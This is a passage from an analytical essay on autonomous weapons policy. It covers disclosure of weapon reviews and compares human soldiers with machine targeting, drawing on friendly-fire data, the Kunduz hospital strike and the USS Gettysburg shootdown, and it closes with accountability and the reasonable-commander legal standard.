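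Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said she was disappointed that procedural disagreements had kept the November 2026 review conference from considering how members implement the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Recording should be easier for autonomous weapons than for mines. Soldiers burying mines under fire may not draw a map, but someone has to enter a drone's permitted area and time limit into a computer before launch, and the computer can keep a copy. These records would help civilians less after a war, since a drone that has exploded or flown home no longer endangers anyone. During the war, the Hague duty to announce danger zones is a closer precedent than the rules on recording mines, especially for weapons that wait at sea.

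### What states publish about their reviews

A state that keeps its weapon's limits secret may still publish how it checks them. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a booklet on its weapon reviews in 2016. Australia described its review procedure in a 2018 paper for the expert group, and the American armed services publish their review regulations. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute collected accounts from several states in a 2017 compendium.

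Published review results are much rarer. The US Army's legal journal printed a review of combat shotguns in 1997, but shotguns had been in use for generations and the review revealed little. No state appears to have published a full review of a weapon that selects its own targets. Such a review would list the conditions in which testers found the weapon unreliable. Even a list of only the tested conditions would show an enemy which conditions had not been tested.

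Outsiders cannot infer much about a state's weapons reviews from treaty membership either. According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September 2026, Ukraine told the expert group that some states outside Additional Protocol I have developed effective reviews, while some parties to it have none.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". In September 2026 the United Kingdom argued that the paragraph on legal reviews was particularly valuable for this encouragement, because sharing practice can build international confidence in the standards that states apply. It was content to keep the sentence on the reviews themselves close to existing law.

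The British argument is plausible when applied to procedures. If a state explains which questions its lawyers ask and who can reject a weapon, other states can notice if nobody asks about decoys. But an exchange of procedures cannot show that a particular drone passed review, and states with weak procedures are the least likely to volunteer them. The draft also let each state decide how much it could share without compromising its security or its contractors' secrets. Türkiye defended that discretion on the day the report was adopted, telling the group that nothing in it required states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

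### Building confidence without publishing the envelope

Confidence-building measures are steps that make an opponent's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. In a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several for military AI. One was an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 accord in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for encounters at sea and agreed to discuss incidents every year. They also discussed marking autonomous vehicles and agreeing on areas where those vehicles would not operate.

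A mark on an autonomous patrol boat would warn a fishing crew not to expect a human to interpret their behaviour. It would also help an enemy choose which boats to try to fool. An agreed no-go area has a similar drawback because either side could shelter there, though this matters less if both are bound to stay out.

States could also compare their judgments on invented weapons. During the September 2026 session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops in which delegates applied legal questions to fictional battles, according to UNODA. If several governments published their reviews of the same fictional drone, readers could see which of them would approve it for use in dust or near a refugee route. The reviews would show each government's standards without disclosing any real weapon, although a state might judge a fictional weapon more strictly than its own.

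### What to disclose, when and to whom

The easiest information to publish is the maximum exposure for each type of weapon. An army could announce that its drone carries one warhead, is never armed for more than 20 minutes and never searches more than 25 square kilometres, while keeping the coordinates and timing of each mission secret. The enemy would gain something by learning that a tank crew can outlast a drone by hiding for 20 minutes. But it would probably learn much the same from the first few wrecks, and it would not know when a second drone was coming. Investigators could use the published limits at once. Outsiders would still not learn how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, which is what they most want to know.

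Disclosure after a delay could cover that too. The mines protocol already lets an army hold back its records until its security no longer requires it. A delay protects more when the weapon changes quickly. Where tactics change every six weeks, disclosing the limits of a year-old software version reveals little, but a navy that keeps one type of seabed mine in service for 30 years would reveal much more. Starting the delay when a version is retired would solve this, but an army could then avoid disclosure by never retiring anything.

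Outsiders would also need assurance that nobody had changed the file after the weapon was approved. On the day of approval, the army could publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string calculated from its contents. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, and any later change to the file would produce a different string. The file should include a long random number, because an enemy could otherwise hash every plausible set of limits until one matched. A matching hash proves that the file is the original, but proving that the drone flew with those settings requires records of each flight. The expert group weakened the case for keeping such records when it dropped traceability, which the United Kingdom had explained as the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its outputs.

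Confidential inspection would give the most information to the fewest people. The weapons convention has no inspectors, but the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons does, and it lets a state cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during some inspections. For the drone, inspectors could run their own images through the sealed software and count the mistakes without seeing the code. If the software made no mistakes, the rule of three would give an upper limit on its error rate for images of that kind.

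Like the army's own tests, this one would miss tricks that nobody had thought of, and a leaked list of its failures would be as useful to the enemy as a captured drone. States that object to sharing source code might accept sealed testing more readily, but they would still have to agree on whom to trust with the results. Inspectors would also have to work mostly in peacetime, because in a war with new software every few weeks, the version they tested might be out of use by the time they reported. They could at least check for this by comparing its hash with that of the current version.

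## Human soldiers as the standard of comparison

Inspectors who count the mistakes a drone's software makes still have to decide how many are too many. Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that the software should make no more mistakes than a soldier would in the same position. Soldiers also fall for decoys, tire, panic and shoot at the wrong vehicle. On this view, a weapon should be at least as predictable as the soldier it replaces, and demanding perfection is unfair because no army has ever achieved it.

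### Who makes the argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the most ambitious version of the comparison with human soldiers. He has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a machine need not protect itself, can wait until it is sure of a target, and feels neither fear nor anger. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The lawyer Marco Sassòli made the related point in 2014 that only human beings can deliberately choose to break the rules. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that automated targeting could reduce harm to civilians.

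The UN's finding that some drone pilots in Ukraine seem to have attacked civilians on purpose supports this side. A drone that attacks only tanks would not chase a cyclist, although a commander who wanted to kill cyclists could give it a different target profile.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reject the demand for perfection but do not use human soldiers as the standard of comparison. They treat predictability as a spectrum and would accept even a very unpredictable weapon under certain conditions if it could do only negligible harm. They would set the acceptable level of risk through deliberation among many parties.

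The soldier standard combines a claim about reliability with one about predictability. A tired sentry may be unreliable, but his officer knows roughly what mistakes tired sentries make. The standard also depends on whom the weapon replaces. The vehicle-hunting drone might replace a pilot watching live video or an artillery battery firing at a map reference, or it might carry out an attack that jamming would otherwise have prevented.

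### How well people do

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), the best-known study of deception in war, examined whether surprise followed attempts at deception in more than a hundred battles and campaigns from 1914 to the 1960s. Whaley concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception themselves. This is probably too strong, because failed tricks leave fewer traces in the records than successful ones. But the victims included well-staffed headquarters with months to think. In 1944 the Allies used dummy landing craft and false radio traffic to invent an army group in south-east England, and German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the Normandy landings.

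Experiments show how fatigue and uncertain information affect individuals. In 2002 Harris Lieberman and colleagues reported that 68 US Navy SEAL trainees reacted more slowly and were worse at spotting faint signals after 72 hours with almost no sleep. In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands reported an experiment in which 24 people decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, using a device that labelled each soldier "friend" or "unknown". Soldiers labelled "unknown" were enemies 67 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on the trial. People who knew that figure relied on the device more appropriately than people who had to guess it.

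The largest body of evidence from real wars is on friendly fire. Charles Shrader's 1982 study of 269 incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*, put friendly fire at under 2 per cent of casualties. The share in the 1991 Gulf War was so much higher that Congress commissioned the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of ways to prevent such deaths. The table's Gulf War count comes from the Los Angeles Times (1991), and its figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq come from Gadsden and Outteridge (2006). The Gaza figures come from the Israeli army, as reported by Ynetnews in December 2023, and from the broadcaster Kan, as reported later by Israel National News.

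| War and army | Killed by own side | Total deaths counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War 1991, US | 35 | 148 killed in action | 24% |
| Iraq 2003, US | 19 | 139 from all causes | 14% |
| Iraq 2003, UK | 6 | 33 from all causes | 18% |
| Gaza to December 2023, Israel | 13 | About 100 in the ground operation | About 13% |
| Gaza, later count, Israel | 31 | 451 | 7% |

These shares rise when an army wins easily and the enemy kills few of its soldiers, even if those soldiers misidentify targets no more often than before, so they are not error rates. If we leave out accidents and illness, friendly fire accounts for 6 of the 14 British deaths in Iraq, or 43 per cent, mainly because the enemy killed so few. Investigators in 1991 could also recognise hits by American tanks from traces of depleted uranium, which earlier investigators could not do, so part of the increase since Vietnam may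 be better counting.

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many times soldiers decided whether to fire, and no army publishes that number. These figures also exclude civilians. Defenders of autonomous weapons can show that people make many fatal mistakes, but they can't give a rate for a weapon to match.

Few published comparisons of people and recognition software exist. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, which means they failed about one time in six. Software from Project Maven, a Pentagon image-analysis programme, was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The report gave too little detail about the trials for outsiders to check them, and the software may have improved in the more than two years since.

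Civilian research suggests that such gaps can close. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and three neural networks the same pictures of everyday objects, distorted in a dozen ways. The networks' accuracy generally fell much faster than people's as the distortion grew. In a 2021 study with 90 people and 85,000 judgments, the same group found that the best new networks beat people on most sets of distorted images. Neither study included an adversary trying to fool the viewer.

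### The Kunduz hospital

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) and U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* describe in detail the mistakes people made in an attack on a hospital.

On the night of 2 October 2015, American special forces were helping Afghan troops retake the city of Kunduz from the Taliban. They had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. An AC-130U gunship, an aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from one side, took off 69 minutes early to support them, so its crew missed the usual briefing. On the way, one of its communications systems failed. Over the city, the crew took defensive measures against a threat from the ground, which made it harder to locate targets precisely.

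The ground force's air controller sent the crew coordinates for a government compound that Afghan troops planned to clear. The crew plotted them and found a field. They searched nearby and saw a large compound about 300 metres away, which was a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). They asked whether this was the target. Fifteen seconds later the controller, who could not see the compound, confirmed that it was. When the crew reported nine men walking about, the controller replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the men were hostile.

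The crew then almost corrected the mistake. The aircraft moved directly overhead, where its sensors were more accurate. An operator re-entered the coordinates and found the right compound, some 400 metres from the hospital. When the crew asked for a description of the target, the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital matched this well enough that the crew returned to it. One crew member complained that the controller was being "very vague".

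The crew opened fire at 2.08 a.m., after watching the hospital for 68 minutes, and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. The investigators counted 30 dead, while Doctors Without Borders (2016), as MSF is known in English, gives 42, including 14 of its staff. The hospital had been on the American military's no-strike list since October 2014, but the crew did not have the list with them and never checked the building's position against it. In his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, called the strike an avoidable accident "caused primarily by human error".

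Kunduz is better evidence for defenders of autonomous weapons than any friendly-fire figure. A drone that compared every target's position with a no-strike list would have held fire, however tired its commander was. But the drone would have needed the list on board, and an army that sends out a crew without the list can also send out a drone without it. No target profile could have identified the right compound, because a government building held by fighters looks much like other buildings.

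### The Gettysburg and the fighter jets

In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a fighter from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. The ship had recently rejoined the group and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the navy's investigation.

That evening the ship was expecting missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Its data link, which shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been down for about three hours. The system that queries aircraft to tell friend from foe kept failing, and the people on watch did not know it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that they believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook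 them for missiles.

The ship fired two missiles within about a minute. The crew of one jet ejected just before impact. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", yet for almost five minutes the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire.

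The investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training and "forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough.

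People fired because a machine had failed to recognise a friend, as in the shooting down of the British Tornado in 2003. An autonomous weapon with the same fault would have had no better information, so the case is poor evidence for replacing human judgment. It is also poor evidence for relying on human judgment, because the people on the ship could have found out about the fault and did not.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

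Suppose 100 soldiers and 100 identical weapons each have a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target today. Each group will make two errors on average. If the soldiers err independently, the chance that none of them makes a mistake is 0.98^100, or 13 per cent, and the chance of ten or more mistakes is about one in 30,000. If the weapons share a flaw that makes them always err together, there is a 98 per cent chance that none fails and a 2 per cent chance that all 100 do.

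| | Independent errors | Half the risk shared | Fully shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no errors | 13% | 36% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 30,000 | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% | 2% |

The middle column assumes a 1 per cent chance of a common failure, with independent errors making up the rest of the risk. Sharing only half the risk makes a disaster hundreds of times more likely, while the average stays the same. An army that compares only averages would treat all three groups as equal. It would also get little warning, since a force with a fully shared flaw performs perfectly on 49 days out of 50.

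Fully shared errors are an extreme case. A hundred copies of the software, each over a different valley, receive different images and may fail almost independently. They fail together when something affects them all at once, such as a weather front or a mass-produced decoy.

Soldiers do not err independently either, because they share orders, rumours and training. At Kunduz, the air controller, his commander and the aircraft's crew all relied on the same vague description. Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann measured shared errors in 2020 by checking whether viewers got the same pictures wrong. People made the same errors as each other more often than chance would predict, and so did neural networks, even those with quite different designs. The overlap between people's errors and networks' errors was little more than chance. A person who checks the machine's choice should therefore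 catch many of its mistakes, as long as the person looks independently.

The Gettysburg's fault also shows how people can limit the damage from a shared flaw. Navy officials told reporters that the problem with identifying friendly aircraft affected ships "across the board", and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. The Gettysburg is the only one publicly known to have shot down an American jet in that campaign. Crews on other ships may have compensated with radio calls and flight schedules, or they may have been luckier.

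One advantage of identical software is that engineers can correct a flaw in every copy, whereas an army has to teach the lesson of Kunduz to each new crew. The navy says it has spent more than $55 million on such corrections since the incident. But as the Go experiments showed, a repaired system may still have a related weakness.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Scharre calls the person who must approve each attack a natural fail-safe, because that person can stop a weapon that has begun to go wrong. People can also use knowledge that nobody thought to give a machine. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a satellite warning of five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

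Petrov is famous partly because such judgment under pressure is uncommon. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth. Training had made the radiologists good at finding what they were looking for, but 20 of them did not report seeing the gorilla.

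At Kunduz, people noticed that something was wrong. The coordinates pointed to a field, nobody on the ground showed hostile intent, and a crew member found the instructions vague. The crew asked questions several times and then accepted the answers. A rule that a gunship may not fire on a building unless somebody has seen it or checked its position would have been a better safeguard than the crew's doubts.

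Machines can follow such rules without tiring or deferring to a commander. They can also hold fire when their readings disagree, as the jammed drone does. But a machine can detect only the kinds of anomaly its designers chose to measure. Soldiers have the greatest advantage in situations nobody foresaw, though the evidence suggests they often fail to use it.

### How fast the damage grows

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how dangerous the task is and how long correction takes. Correcting human soldiers can also take a long time. When a crewed gunship attacked the MSF hospital in Kunduz, MSF staff began phoning at 2.19 a.m., and the firing stopped at about 2.38. If the gunship fired at a steady rate, about 130 of its 211 rounds came after the first call. Several headquarters had to work out who was shooting at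 what before anyone could give the order to stop.

A drone with one warhead would have done less damage than the gunship, even if nobody could have called it off. That advantage disappears if the army launches many such drones without checking their results. Autonomy also removes the pauses in which a soldier might reconsider, although the Gettysburg's crew had almost no time to do so.

### Who answers for the error

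The American inquiry at Kunduz identified 16 service members whose conduct might deserve discipline. Commanders suspended some, removed one officer from command, and ordered reprimands, counselling and retraining, but brought no criminal charges. Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime, a term that U.S. Central Command says is typically reserved for intentional acts. MSF had asked for an independent international inquiry, which did not take place.

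The navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025 but withheld the names and penalties of the others involved. Human responsibility in practice therefore falls well short of the ideal that critics sometimes compare machines to.

One practical advantage of human soldiers is that investigators can question them after a mistake. Those at Kunduz interviewed more than 65 witnesses, who could explain what they had believed and why. A drone's record can show what its sensors detected and which rule it applied, but engineers may struggle to explain why a learned recogniser classified a tractor as a tank. States in the expert group agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. Responsibility for the drone's mistake would therefore fall mainly on the commander who launched it, who may know less about the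 mistake than the crew at Kunduz knew about theirs.

### What a reasonable commander could expect

Defenders reply that the law does not demand certainty from commanders. At Nuremberg in 1948, American judges acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, and the judges assessed his decision by the situation as it appeared to him at the time. In the 2003 case of General Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Defenders conclude that a commander who uses a drone that has passed careful tests acts as reasonably as one who sends out trained soldiers.

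This works when the tests resemble the mission. The commander then has grounds to expect few errors, and an unforeseen accident would not make the launch unlawful. It works less well if the commander knows the 2 per cent average but not what causes the failures. A reasonable person would want to know whether today's dust is one of the causes, and the average does not show this. With soldiers, a commander can draw on experience of how people behave in dust, and the soldiers can report that they can't see.

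The "reasonably well-informed" standard does not excuse every kind of ignorance. The captain of the Gettysburg did not know that his identification system was failing, but investigators faulted him because he could have understood the problem and reduced the risk. He could ask his crew, but if nobody has found out when a drone's software fails, nobody can tell its commander. Defenders would call a resulting accident unforeseeable. The ICRC would call the launch blind firing, because the commander knew beforehand that the failure conditions were unknown.
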